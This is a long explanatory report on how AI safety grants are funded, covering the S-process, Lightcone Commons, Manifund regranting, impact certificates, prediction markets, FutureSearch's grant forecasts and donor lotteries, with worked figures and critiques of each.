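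Even Zach thought SFF did much more good than harm. He guessed that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and he liked the basic idea of letting people with different views each fund what they think best.

SFF had planned to announce its main results in September 2026 and the results of the three smaller rounds by the end of November. As of December 5, it does not appear to have published any of them.

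### Lightcone Commons

Habryka opened Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to let many funders use a version of the S-process. In a conversation with Austin Chen, *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he called SFF risk-averse and too opinionated about which grants it allows. He gave the example of a lifetime ban on funding people who appear to advocate violence, which he said covered jokes in which a fictional character does so. Because he runs Lightcone Commons, he has an interest in how the two compare.

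Each evaluator on the platform ranks projects by funding priority. An evaluator might assign the first $100,000 to one project, then fund a second until another dollar there is worth no more than a dollar given to a third. Funders can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators in the same way and use those evaluators' rankings to allocate the money. A funder might follow Alice until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's, then divide further money between them.

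When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $1 million and will support a project up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and will go up to $150,000:

- They share the first $100,000 in the ratio of one to three, so the smaller funder pays $25,000 and the larger pays $75,000.
- Only the larger funder wants to pay for the next $50,000, so it covers all of it.
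- The smaller funder pays $25,000 in total and the larger pays $125,000.

If the smaller funder were the one willing to go up to $150,000, each would pay $75,000.

This rule allows some free riding. In the first case, the smaller funder could save $25,000 by pretending to have no interest in the project, which would still get its $150,000 from the larger funder. Habryka considers the rule good enough for people to use honestly. Mowshowitz agrees that funders could game it somewhat, but thinks the others would notice.

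In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invited anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join the platform. Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to the platform. Large funders can get a discount. The evaluators' fee pays for work that many people do for little or no pay, but it also gives evaluators a financial stake in attracting money.

Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about 10 hours reading the evaluators' work and watching their debates. He suggests about 50 hours for those who want to choose projects directly. Funders can withdraw until the end of a round. Once they have all approved their final grants, they have two months to pay, and the platform permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

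| | S-process in 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Tallinn | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others |
| Timetable | One main round a year, with about five months from deadline to decisions | A round every three months, with about two months from deadline to decisions |
| Getting into a round | Usually requires a speculation grant | Requires no earlier grant, and evaluators can add groups that didn't apply |
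| Evaluators' duties | Skim about 200 applications, form opinions on 50 and attend meetings | Rank any number of projects, with no required meetings |
| Matching pledges | Special treatment in the algorithm | No special treatment |
| Special tracks | Freedom and Fairness | None |

Funders on the new platform can also appoint people to make immediate grants, much like speculators. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award repays the giver's budget and the project gets the other $40,000.

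Letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field should give them more time for the ones they understand. Mowshowitz planned to work this way. But no evaluator has to examine every application, so a project in an unpopular field may get no serious reading. A screening team reads and labels each application, which may help an evaluator find such a project.

### The first Lightcone round

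Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, with grants announced around October 22. By November, Lightcone Commons had announced in *The commons without the tragedy* that the grants were decided. In a LessWrong post, *Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (2026), one evaluator said Lightcone's headline totals were wrong because they left out grants that the recipients or funders had kept private.

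This evaluator earned about $100,000 and directed about $5 million, roughly a quarter of the round's money if the round came close to its expected size. About 53% of the $5 million went to policy work, 26% to projects meant to improve public reasoning, 17% to advocacy and 4% to AI safety research. The evaluator was unsure what good safety research looks like and worried that some safety research helps AI companies. The largest awards on the public part of the list were $1.24 million for Sparrow, a proposed venue where AI safety researchers could meet people from politics, and $1.16 million for the video team at 80,000 Hours, a careers organization.

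The $5 million in grants reached $11.2 million down the evaluator's list, because other people paid for some of the same projects and funders had rejected others. The rejections don't necessarily contradict the platform's promise of no vetoes, because a funder can refuse to pay for a recommendation without stopping anyone else from paying.

The evaluator had not expected to direct so much money and was told that the likely reason was their unusual list, which was the second least similar to the main picks. This makes sense under the platform's rules. A funder who follows an evaluator pays for that evaluator's top choices only if other evaluators' money hasn't already covered them. Otherwise, the money goes to projects further down the list. The system therefore rewards evaluators for finding projects that others have missed. It also directs money to projects that only one person likes, including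 any that everyone else had good reason to avoid.

Giving evaluators more freedom hasn't solved the problem of time. The evaluator would have worked longer if the final sum had been clear in advance. The evaluator had also forgotten the details behind a $100,000 award to an MIT study, and explained it only by saying that it had seemed sensible. Most grantmakers would probably not admit this in public, so the admission doesn't show that the platform's evaluators are less careful than others. Funders can use the account to decide how much to trust the next list.

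The same openness also adds to a problem Mowshowitz raised in 2021, which is that applicants write for the evaluators. In the post, the evaluator asks for projects on legal liability, effective lobbying and better public reasoning, and tells applicants to explain who respects their work. This saves time for people whose projects don't fit, but everyone else can use it to decide how to describe theirs. A reader of Mowshowitz's 2026 post asked whether applicants should study what usually gets funded or whether that would count as gaming the system.

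Having several evaluators reduces this problem only if they want different things. An applicant to Lightcone Commons needs to persuade only one evaluator who directs enough money, and can now read what some evaluators like. The evaluator who directed the $5 million also leads a new fund, sponsored by Ought, for work on public reasoning. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applications to that fund also enter the platform's standard round, so other evaluators can still support a project that the fund's leader turns down.

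## Regranting: giving experts their own budgets

In regranting, a donor divides money among several experts, and each can spend a share without anyone else's agreement, so no algorithm is needed to combine their judgements. A regrant is much like a speculation grant, except that no full round follows.

### How a regrant works

Manifund has run the best-known program in AI safety since 2023. A grant goes through these steps:

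1. A donor gives money to Manifund, a 501(c)(3) charity, and either picks the regrantors or lets Manifund pick them. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its costs.
2. A regrantor finds a project, often through friends or colleagues, and publishes the amount and the reasons for the grant.
3. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to the regrantor most of the time.
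4. Manifund pays the recipient, within a week if the project is urgent.
5. Regrantors who choose well can get more money. In 2023, Manifund increased Evan Hubinger's budget after he turned out to be the most active of its large regrantors.

Regranting's main advantage over a committee is speed. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation, while applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund waited 54 days on average. A regrantor can also back a project that colleagues would have voted down. This exposes the program to the unilateralist's curse, the risk that a harmful project gets funded because one regrantor overestimates its value. Manifund's veto is the main protection against it.

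With regranting, one named person is responsible for each grant, which isn't the case when grants are decided by an average score. Joel Becker, an AI researcher with a $50,000 regranting budget in 2023, wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that not wanting to look foolish in front of his peers made him question his reasoning much more than he had when giving away his own money.

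The drawback is that several regrantors may research the same applicant. In the discussion of Manifund's launch, a commenter who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund preferred its practice of averaging votes, and suggested hiring one person to investigate applicants for all the regrantors. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, was open to this but thought speed mattered more for grants under about $20,000. Separate budgets can also cause delays. Chen later recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research. Everyone considered both obviously good, but nobody was sure who should pay for them.

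### The FTX Future Fund's experiment

The Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pioneered this model in February 2022 with 21 regrantors, whose names it did not publish. By April, more than 100 people had budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial and paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants.

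The fund's staff described the trial in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). Regrantors had made 168 grants worth $31 million across all causes, including 60 for AI worth $11 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Most of the money went to a few projects. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 totaled $23 million, while 110 grants of less than $50,000 totaled $2 million.

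Staff usually approved a grant within 72 hours and said they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call for applications, but that excludes the regrantors' own time. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion special weight. The regrantors therefore helped mainly by finding projects, and only about $6 million in grants depended on trusting their judgement over the staff's.

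The trial could have produced much better evidence, because the fund had partly randomized who received a budget and who could only recommend grants. The fund planned a systematic review for October, but the staff do not appear to have published one. FTX collapsed in November, and Beckstead and colleagues resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised.

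### Manifund's first regrantors

Manifund revived the idea in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and some money of its own. The donor chose five prominent experts, who could each grant up to about $400,000. Manifund chose 11 others, some with little or no grantmaking experience, and gave them about $50,000 each.

The prominent experts were too busy to look for projects. Hubinger made nine grants, but much of the group's money was still unspent a few weeks before the end of the year. Three of the experts then recommended so many grants that the money ran out, and Manifund had to reject two that it would normally have approved. Manifund rated this half of the program 7 out of 10 and the smaller budgets 8 out of 10. At the midpoint, the donor thought the grants were somewhat better than expected.

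FTX's bankruptcy estate is suing Manifund and a related company, Manifold Markets, for at least $1.5 million, and the case was unresolved in September 2026, according to Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. Manifund has also hired Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm and went to prison for her part in the fraud. She had worked there for two months under a pseudonym before Chen and Carol (2026) revealed who she was in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*. Chen said Ellison had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions in Manifund's database. One reader called the hire "truly terrible judgment" that would hurt other organizations too. Donors depend on Manifund to hold their money and keep accurate records, so both the lawsuit and the errors matter to them.

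### What the grant index shows

Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, shows that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million and averaging about $15,400 per grant.

The dashboard's full index for the latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Half were for about $6,500 or less, and the ten largest made up 43% of the total. Among regrantors, Ryan Kidd made 38 grants averaging $5,600, many of them for travel or small research projects, while Becker made 11 averaging $32,000. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 do not appear in the index.

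### The successes Manifund names

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund listed its best grants in hindsight. Timaeus came first, based on the startup-style calculation described earlier. The table shows how much funding the other grantees had from elsewhere.

| Project | Regrants | Other funding at that stage | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200 in 2023 | None, and he was unsure whether to ask | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million |
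| Neuronpedia, software for studying the inside of AI models | $2,500 in 2023 | None | Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it |
| Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher | $25,000 in 2023 | $25,000 from an individual donor | Leads model transparency work at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge | $190,000 in 2024 | Manifund mentions none | Became a standard test in its subfield |
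| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 in 2023–24 | No outside funding, and a budget of $35,000 a year | Five full-time staff and money from Coefficient Giving |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | $335,000 in 2023 | $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | About 40 staff, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Becker's grant to Long is the best argument for regranting. Becker knew that Long, an expert on AI consciousness, had experiments ready to run but was hesitant to ask for support. A fund that waits for applications would probably have missed him. Becker paid for five weeks that Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Eleos later carried out the first welfare evaluation officially commissioned by an AI company, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

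Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game and later became research software. Its first supporters deserve credit for backing a capable person early, but they did not foresee what the project would become.

Apollo is the weakest example because the regrants made up about 14% of its first $2.3 million and two larger funders had already examined it. Manifund concedes that this makes the grant less exciting, but still estimates a roughly tenfold return, based on a guess about how much Apollo raised from investors in 2026.

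Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the WMDP grant from his regranting budget. The money paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on weapons and hacking, which researchers use to check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. As with Apollo, this later use shows that the project was valuable, but not that it needed a regrantor to fund it.

### How the other grants did

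These projects and Timaeus together received about $740,000, or 15% of what regrantors have given. The dashboard quotes regrantors' reasons for many of the larger grants but gives no results, so donors can't tell from it how many grants failed.

In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson described a grant with a middling result. Two regrantors, one of them Neel Nanda, gave Gavin Leech $9,000 to update a survey of AI safety research, and their support helped him raise another $17,000 from Open Philanthropy and others. Leech published the survey, but it got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and he never produced a planned version for policymakers. Nanda thought less of the grant than Richardson did.

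Richardson also named three grants, worth $550,000 in total, that did not suit regranting:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund, gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a confidential benchmark. Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that the benchmark would speed up AI development.
- Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at his own organization. Donors who wanted to support it could have given to the Center for AI Safety directly.
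- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group whose leaders, Richardson feared, lacked the experience to manage its growth. Gleave stood by the grant because SaferAI was one of very few such groups with any influence in the EU and could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

Chen added that these might still be good grants, even though the groups didn't need a regrantor to discover them. The review therefore provides little information about projects that achieved nothing.

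Regrantors have continued to fund well-known groups. In the latest cycle, Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, received $135,000, and Apart Research received $115,000. Together, the three groups received 31% of the money. Manifund had advised regrantors that big funders probably already know about any organization that has raised more than $1 million. But well-known groups can still be short of money, and two regrantors said Lightcone had trouble getting grants from the usual sources. Becker's $150,000 grant to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, is closer to the program's original purpose.

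### Regrantors who use their own money

In 2026 Manifund began inviting people with at least $50,000 to give to become self-funded regrantors. They choose the grants, and Manifund handles the legal agreements and payments. This is especially useful for money in donor-advised funds, most of which pay only established charities, because Manifund can pass the money on to an independent researcher or a new company.

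It can also arrange loans and investments. Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund set up a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch and a $400,000 investment in the company Equistamp. Repayments and profits normally return to the regrantor's account for further use.

Manifund particularly wants to recruit employees of AI companies, and would like them to fund part of their own budgets. It says these employees have often been its best regrantors but had little money to spare until recently. The list of people it hopes to recruit includes Nanda, of Google DeepMind, and at least six people at Anthropic, though not everyone on the list has agreed. Most Anthropic stock is still restricted, so much of the money from employees may arrive after the 2026 program.

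Self-funding removes one of the checks in the original model, in which a donor who loses confidence in a regrantor can move the money to someone else. People spending their own money can continue even if they choose grants badly. Publishing their reasons at least lets others criticize them.

In 2025 Manifund mostly didn't recruit professional grantmakers as regrantors, because they already had access to money. It now invites staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures, who may come across projects too small or unusual for their employers to fund.

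Manifund can repeat the 2025 program if it raises $2 million from donors. With $5 million, it would start by giving 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Those budgets total $4 million, leaving up to $1 million to reward good choices.

### Does an amateur's first $100,000 beat a professional's last?

Manifund argues that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." The idea is that most experts know of a few excellent opportunities that a foundation would never hear about.

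Becker's experience supports this, but suggests the advantage may run out well before $100,000. He thought Long's $7,200 grant was by far his best, and he had known from the first day that he wanted to make it. He wrote that after about $10,000, donors were betting on his taste rather than his private information. Of his eight grants, only Long's came from private information he already had, and only one other came from asking his contacts for recommendations.

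He still thought the later grants were worth making, and estimated that he could have spent more than $400,000 in five months. Chen thought most regrantors with small budgets could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Becker doubted this, because more than 30% of Manifund's money had gone to MATS, Apollo and the Long-Term Future Fund, and he didn't think any of them benefited much from regranting. The three well-known groups received about the same share in the latest cycle.

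The comparison also depends on how much good a professional grantmaker does with its last $100,000. If Julian Hazell is right that Coefficient's technical grants stayed about as good per dollar as they grew, its last $100,000 does nearly as much good as its average $100,000, which would be hard for a part-time regrantor to beat.

Regranting also takes far more time per dollar. Becker estimated that a process like his would take about 59 hours to grant $51,000, or roughly $860 per hour of work. Coefficient's three technical investigators directed at least $23,000 per hour of work in 2025, even if each worked 2,000 hours. Regranting can still make sense if experts find projects during their normal work, but it would be a slow way to spend the sums now expected from AI companies' employees.

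Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of grants directly. Outside reviewers could do so by taking a random sample of regrants and a sample of grants that a professional fund barely approved, then judging the results two years later without knowing who funded them.

Even if Manifund's claim is right, it supports only part of the $5 million plan. Of the $4 million in starting budgets, $1.5 million would give the 15 proven regrantors their second $100,000 each. Giving 40 people $100,000 each would fit the claim better, but Manifund would have to find 40 people with good judgement and enough time to use it.

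## Impact certificates, prizes and forecasts

Committees and regrantors judge a project before anyone has done the work. In retroactive funding, the funder waits for the results and then decides what they were worth. The simplest form is a prize, but a prize doesn't cover costs in the meantime. Some funders have therefore brought in investors, who pay for the project up front and receive an impact certificate, a tradable claim on the credit for it. If the work proves valuable, a later funder buys the certificate and the investors may make a profit.

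### What the price tells a funder

Suppose Tidewater, the invented testing charity, needs $50,000 to write a new test. An investor pays $25,000 for half of the certificate, and someone else buys the other half. A foundation has said it would pay $75,000 for a test that two AI companies use. The investor gets $37,500 if two companies adopt the test and nothing if they don't.

Her decision depends on the chance of success:

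- At 80%, her expected payment is 0.8 × $37,500 = $30,000, which is $5,000 more than her stake.
- At 50%, it is $18,750, which is $6,250 less than her stake.
- She breaks even at two in three ($25,000 ÷ $37,500).

An investor who wants a profit will therefore pay only if she thinks the chance is better than two in three. If, a year later, the whole certificate trades at $60,000, investors put the chance at about 80%. The foundation can leave these predictions to investors and only check who uses the test.

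This can save the foundation money if investors choose projects better than it does. Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives an example. If each project costs $1 million and a quarter of the foundation's choices succeed, it spends an average of $4 million per success. An investor who is right half the time spends $2 million. Both come out ahead if the foundation buys a successful project from the investor for between $2 million and $4 million.

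The system works less well for projects that are obviously good. If everyone can see that a $1 million project will do $5 million of good, the first investor to fund it could make up to $4 million just for being first. Letting founders keep the profit would reward the people doing the work, but it could make that work much more expensive. One of Alexander's reviewers mentioned an AI safety researcher on an ordinary six-figure salary whose work might be worth $10 million a year to large foundations. Alexander was "extremely split" on whether founders should get rich this way.

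Even after waiting for the results, the foundation has to base its price on adoption, which is still only a proxy for reduced risk.

### From the 2015 impact purchase to the 2023 trial

In *$10k of experimental EA funding*, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace (2015) offered to buy the credit for finished projects in ten rounds of $1,000. Sellers named the lowest sum for which they would undo the good they had done, and an auction combined these asking prices with the buyers' own estimates of impact. Christiano and Grace planned to buy only part of the credit for each project, and there were no investors.

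In the first round, the buyers received eight submissions and bought two. One was Ben Kuhn's review of research on donation matching. They valued the whole review at about $1,200, and Kuhn sold them half. In *Explaining impact purchases*, he told readers to now consider the review only half as much of a good deed on his part.

According to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), the buyers compared projects by how much charitable giving each would stimulate. They found it hard to do this accurately without spending more time than such small sums justified. They didn't try to value a mentoring project, and they avoided joint work unless the participants had already divided the credit. *Rounds 1 – 5* (2015) records purchases in every round completed by then.

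Alexander and Manifold Markets, the company Manifund grew out of, added investors in 2023. They promised at least $20,000 for good forecasting projects, and investors put $33,220 into 18 of them. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and the median valuation became its price. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* (2023) reported that these prices totaled $21,125. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, bringing the total to $31,125.

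Even with the higher offers, only three of the 18 projects made money for their investors. Two founders who had kept shares were due $4,324 of the total, so investors as a group could recover at most 81 cents per dollar.

The biggest winner was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. One investor had bought the whole certificate for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. The teacher had expected about 10 students and got 60. Alexander could also reach an estimate of $100,000 by guessing how many students would later give money or take useful jobs, but he didn't trust it. The judges knew how many students had come but still had to guess what the course was worth.

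How the judges' valuations were combined also mattered. Four judges put a low value on an attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India, while Marcus Abramovitch valued it at $50,000. The median was $1,000, but the average would have been at least $10,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges had to predict its success, which certificates were supposed to spare them from doing. Alexander let the certificate holders choose between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

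Investors and judges also valued projects differently. The best-funded project subsidized betting on a prediction market, and the judges saw little need for it. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of market forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and Alexander and Chen judged it worth $6,000. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, and one of the organizers at Manifund wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they might have given it 6.

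### The 2024 market

The next market was for the 317 proposals that Alexander had turned down for ordinary grants. About 140 applicants were interested and eligible, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when Astral Codex Ten announced the market. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider buying successful certificates. They would treat each one like a new application whose success was already certain. To avoid running an unlicensed stock market, Manifund would pay investors only in money they could give to other charities.

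Investors funded 12 projects, for about $50,000 in total. To attract more interest, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave them $500 each to invest. One volunteer received another $5,000 after writing thoughtful comments. The volunteers mostly enjoyed choosing projects, but some found the shares and auctions extremely confusing.

Two smaller experiments had even less success with investors. Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects for users of its sister site, and the best of them had received no investment at the start. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. It had also let entrants in an Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI sell their rights to any prize money, but few entered through its site and none of the winners did.

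After these trials, Manifund (2024) reported that it had not found a use for certificates that led to better funding decisions. In a separate review of 2023, Manifund (2024) had rated them 7 out of 10 and described them as "working as intended, but not yet hitting product/market fit." The trials show that a small team can sell certificates and pay for results, but they provide little evidence about how professional investors would behave in a market with many buyers and large sums at stake.

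The 2024 investors also had to wait. The funders were due to buy certificates in 2025, but in October Astral Codex Ten announced that Alexander had not yet dealt with the certificates. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the five possible buyers, is now closing. Investors therefore have to predict whether a project will succeed and whether anyone will still want to buy its certificates.

### Investors don't pay for the harm

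Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a more serious objection in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). Investors profit if a project does good, but if it does harm they lose only what they paid. A disastrous project's certificate is worth nothing, the same as a useless one's. Investors can therefore make money from a project that everyone expects to do more harm than good.

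Alexander illustrated this with a $1 million malaria project that does $5 million of good but has a 25% chance of side effects costing $100 million. Its expected value is $5 million − 0.25 × $100 million = −$20 million. A foundation would buy the certificate only if there were no side effects, so an investor could expect 0.75 × $5 million = $3.75 million, almost four times the $1 million invested.

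Careful buyers can't solve this by themselves, because the price depends on whoever will pay the most. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here a gamble that happens to turn out well also attracts buyers who would have refused to fund it beforehand, and who may believe in hindsight that it was never very risky. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially worried about work on extinction risks, where a project might speed up AI development or intensify competition between companies.

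People have proposed several remedies:

- Buyers could refuse to pay more than a project was worth in expectation before it began. This would remove the reward for harmful gambles, but only if every buyer followed the rule. Buyers would also have to judge the original plan, which certificates were meant to make unnecessary.
- Investors could put up collateral and lose it if the project did harm. In the malaria example, they would have to risk $11 million on a $1 million project before the gamble stopped being profitable (0.25 × $11 million = $2.75 million, their expected profit). Collateral on that scale would also put off investors in good but risky projects.
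- Investors could buy insurance against the harm. A fair premium in the same example would be $25 million, enough to stop the project, but someone would have to estimate the risk in advance. And after an AI catastrophe, there might be nobody left to pay or collect.
- The people running a market could refuse to list dangerous projects, cap prices or limit resale.

Betting against harmful projects wouldn't help. If a project's certificate has a 10% chance of ending up worth $1 million, and is otherwise worth nothing, it is worth $100,000 to an investor now, however much harm the project might do. Anyone who bet that it was worth less would lose money on average.

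The team behind Impact Markets, an online marketplace that held a small contest in 2022, replied that ordinary prizes create the same incentive and don't routinely cause disasters. It also promised to remove dangerous projects. The comparison with prizes is reasonable for small contests, but if professional investors joined a market, they could put far more money into a risky project.

Screening is probably the most practical remedy. In the call for applications to the 2024 market, quoted on the archive page *Manifund*, Alexander described AI safety as an especially dangerous area for certificates and promised to screen out projects that might do severe harm. This makes sense, but it means someone still has to evaluate projects before they start.

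### Why a market can mislead a donor

Donors can also use predictions without selling any credit. For example, a market could take bets on whether companies will adopt Tidewater's test if a foundation funds it, and refund all the bets if the foundation doesn't. A second market could cover the case where the foundation declines. The difference between the two prices isn't necessarily the effect of the grant.

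Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) explains why this can be wrong. Suppose half of all testing charities are well run. Companies adopt 60% of the well-run charities' tests and 20% of the others', whether or not the charities receive a grant. The foundation's staff can usually tell which charities are well run, so they fund 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Companies will then adopt 56% of the tests from funded charities (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%) and 24% of the tests from unfunded ones. Accurate markets would show this gap of 32 percentage points even though the grants had no effect, because traders can infer from a grant that the foundation's staff found something they liked.

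A promise to follow the market doesn't fix this. Suppose a funder will support whichever of two projects has the higher price. A trader thinks the first has a 60% chance of success. She thinks the second is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, and puts the chance that it will succeed at 59%. She may still pay more for a bet on the second. If it is bound to fail, other traders will probably discover this and push its price down, so the funder will choose the first project and she will get her money back. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed making decisions with such markets, replied that the traders and the decision-maker should use the same kind of probability, but took no position on which kind.

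Making some decisions at random solves the problem, because a random grant reveals nothing about what the funder knows. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) suggests funding 5% of proposals at random, settling the bets on those and refunding the other bets. The funder can then use the market prices to choose another 10%. With 100 proposals, five would get money regardless of merit, which is an expensive way to get reliable forecasts.

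### FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 proposals

FutureSearch asks its AI forecaster for a "decision forecast", which gives the probability of one outcome with the donor's grant and without it. The forecast is supposed to account for how other funders would respond to the donor's choice, but not for anything the grant merely reveals about the project.

In August 2026, FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applied this method to 18 AI safety proposals. For each one, the forecaster considered no gift, a partial gift and a gift of the full amount still needed. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total, and the forecaster read an average of 39 pages per proposal. Each question asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action based on the group's new work.

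The table shows eight of the proposals. The last column divides the gain by the cost.

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift | Gain in points | Full gift | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, a lobbying group | 250 lawmakers outside the US back its campaign statements | 39% | 70% | 31 | $1 million | 3.1 |
| Evitable, a campaign group | Two national politicians or civil society groups join or cite its campaigns | 57% | 83% | 26 | $1.49 million | 1.7 |
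| GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how a model was trained | One recognized outside body uses or cites this work | 11% | 27% | 16 | $2.47 million | 0.6 |
| Understanding Trust, Abram Demski's theoretical research | Two safety groups adopt the research | 22% | 33% | 11 | $144,000 | 7.6 |
| AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers do research | Recognized safety groups adopt two of its projects | 16% | 26% | 10 | $50,000 | 20.0 |
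| Transluce, which builds tools for examining models | Two AI companies or government institutes document using them in official tests | 21% | 31% | 10 | $1.96 million | 0.5 |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 49% | 3 | $589,000 | 0.5 |
| Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism | Two official government proceedings cite its journalism | 78% | 81% | 3 | $171,000 | 1.8 |

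ControlAI ranks first among the 18 by total gain but sixth by gain per dollar, where AI Safety Camp ranks first. The first $250,000 to ControlAI adds 15 points, or 6 per $100,000, while the other $750,000 adds 16 points, or about 2 per $100,000. AI Safety Camp gains 20 points per $100,000 but asked for only $50,000, so a donor with $1 million can't get that rate on the whole sum.

Neither order shows which proposal is worth the most, and FutureSearch warns against reading its ranking that way, because the outcomes differ in importance. AI Safety Camp gains about 6.5 times as many points per dollar as ControlAI. A donor who thinks 250 lawmakers' support is worth ten times as much as two adopted projects would therefore prefer ControlAI, while a donor who opposes ControlAI's campaign would have no reason to fund it.

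The gains also depend on how hard each target is to reach. Tarbell already had a 78% chance of reaching its target, so no gift could add more than 22 percentage points. If the target had been ten citations instead of two, the same money might have made a larger difference. ControlAI already had between 120 and 130 qualifying lawmakers, so it probably had a high chance of reaching 150 without a gift, and a gift could add little to that chance.

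The forecasts are more useful for finding out whether a group needs the money. In explaining its Timaeus forecast, FutureSearch noted that Timaeus had merged into Resolution since posting its proposal in 2024, so another $589,000 would change little. A donor who relied on the old fundraising page could easily have missed the merger.

FutureSearch didn't contact any of the applicants and checked the most important claims for only three proposals. It warns that the forecaster may underweight red flags that hardly affect the chance of adoption. For example, a founder's dishonesty might matter a lot to a donor but not make a citation much less likely.

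To test its product, FutureSearch gave the same three questions to an ordinary Claude agent. The agent put ControlAI's chance without a gift at 55%, while FutureSearch put it at 39%, partly because the agent accepted the group's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, the agent's estimate was 28% and FutureSearch's was 11%. Here the agent found useful evidence that FutureSearch missed, including the chief executive's place on an EU scientific panel. These differences of 16 and 17 points are larger than the median gain of 13 points across the 18 proposals. Some of the error may cancel when a forecaster subtracts one chance from another, but readers can't check this because FutureSearch didn't publish the agent's estimates of the gains.

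### What scoring the forecasts could show

After 2028, anyone can check which of the 18 outcomes happened. FutureSearch's figures imply about six successes if no donor acts on the study, and between eight and nine if a donor fully funds every proposal. Fifteen successes, or only one, would suggest that the forecasts were badly off. The scores could also show whether FutureSearch did better than the Claude agent on the three proposals both considered, though three results would be weak evidence.

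Scoring the gains will be much harder. If ControlAI receives $1 million and reaches 250 lawmakers, that counts in favor of the 70% forecast, but nobody will see what would have happened without the money. Comparing funded groups with unfunded ones has the same problem as the markets, because donors will probably choose groups that were already more likely to succeed.

A donor could avoid this by choosing at random which proposals to fund, but 18 proposals are too few. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 180 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 14 points, the average predicted.

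## Donor lotteries and pooled funds

Understanding a safety group's plans takes about as long for a $5,000 gift as for a $5 million one. Suppose a donor with $5,000 needs 40 hours to choose well and values her time at $50 an hour. Her research costs $2,000, so it is worth doing only if it makes her gift at least 40% more useful. *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016) gives the more extreme example of a donor who spends 1,000 hours deciding where to give $1,000.

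Small donors can share this cost by pooling their money. In a donor lottery, one donor is drawn at random and decides where all the money goes. In a pooled fund, appointed managers decide.

### How a donor lottery works

Suppose 20 donors each put $5,000 into a pot of $100,000, and a lottery picks one of them to direct all of it. Each has a 5% chance of winning, so on average each still directs $5,000 (0.05 × $100,000). Only the winner needs to do any research. If each donor would otherwise have spent 40 hours on it, the group spends 40 hours instead of 800. With time valued at $50 an hour, the cost of research falls from 40% of the pot to 2%.

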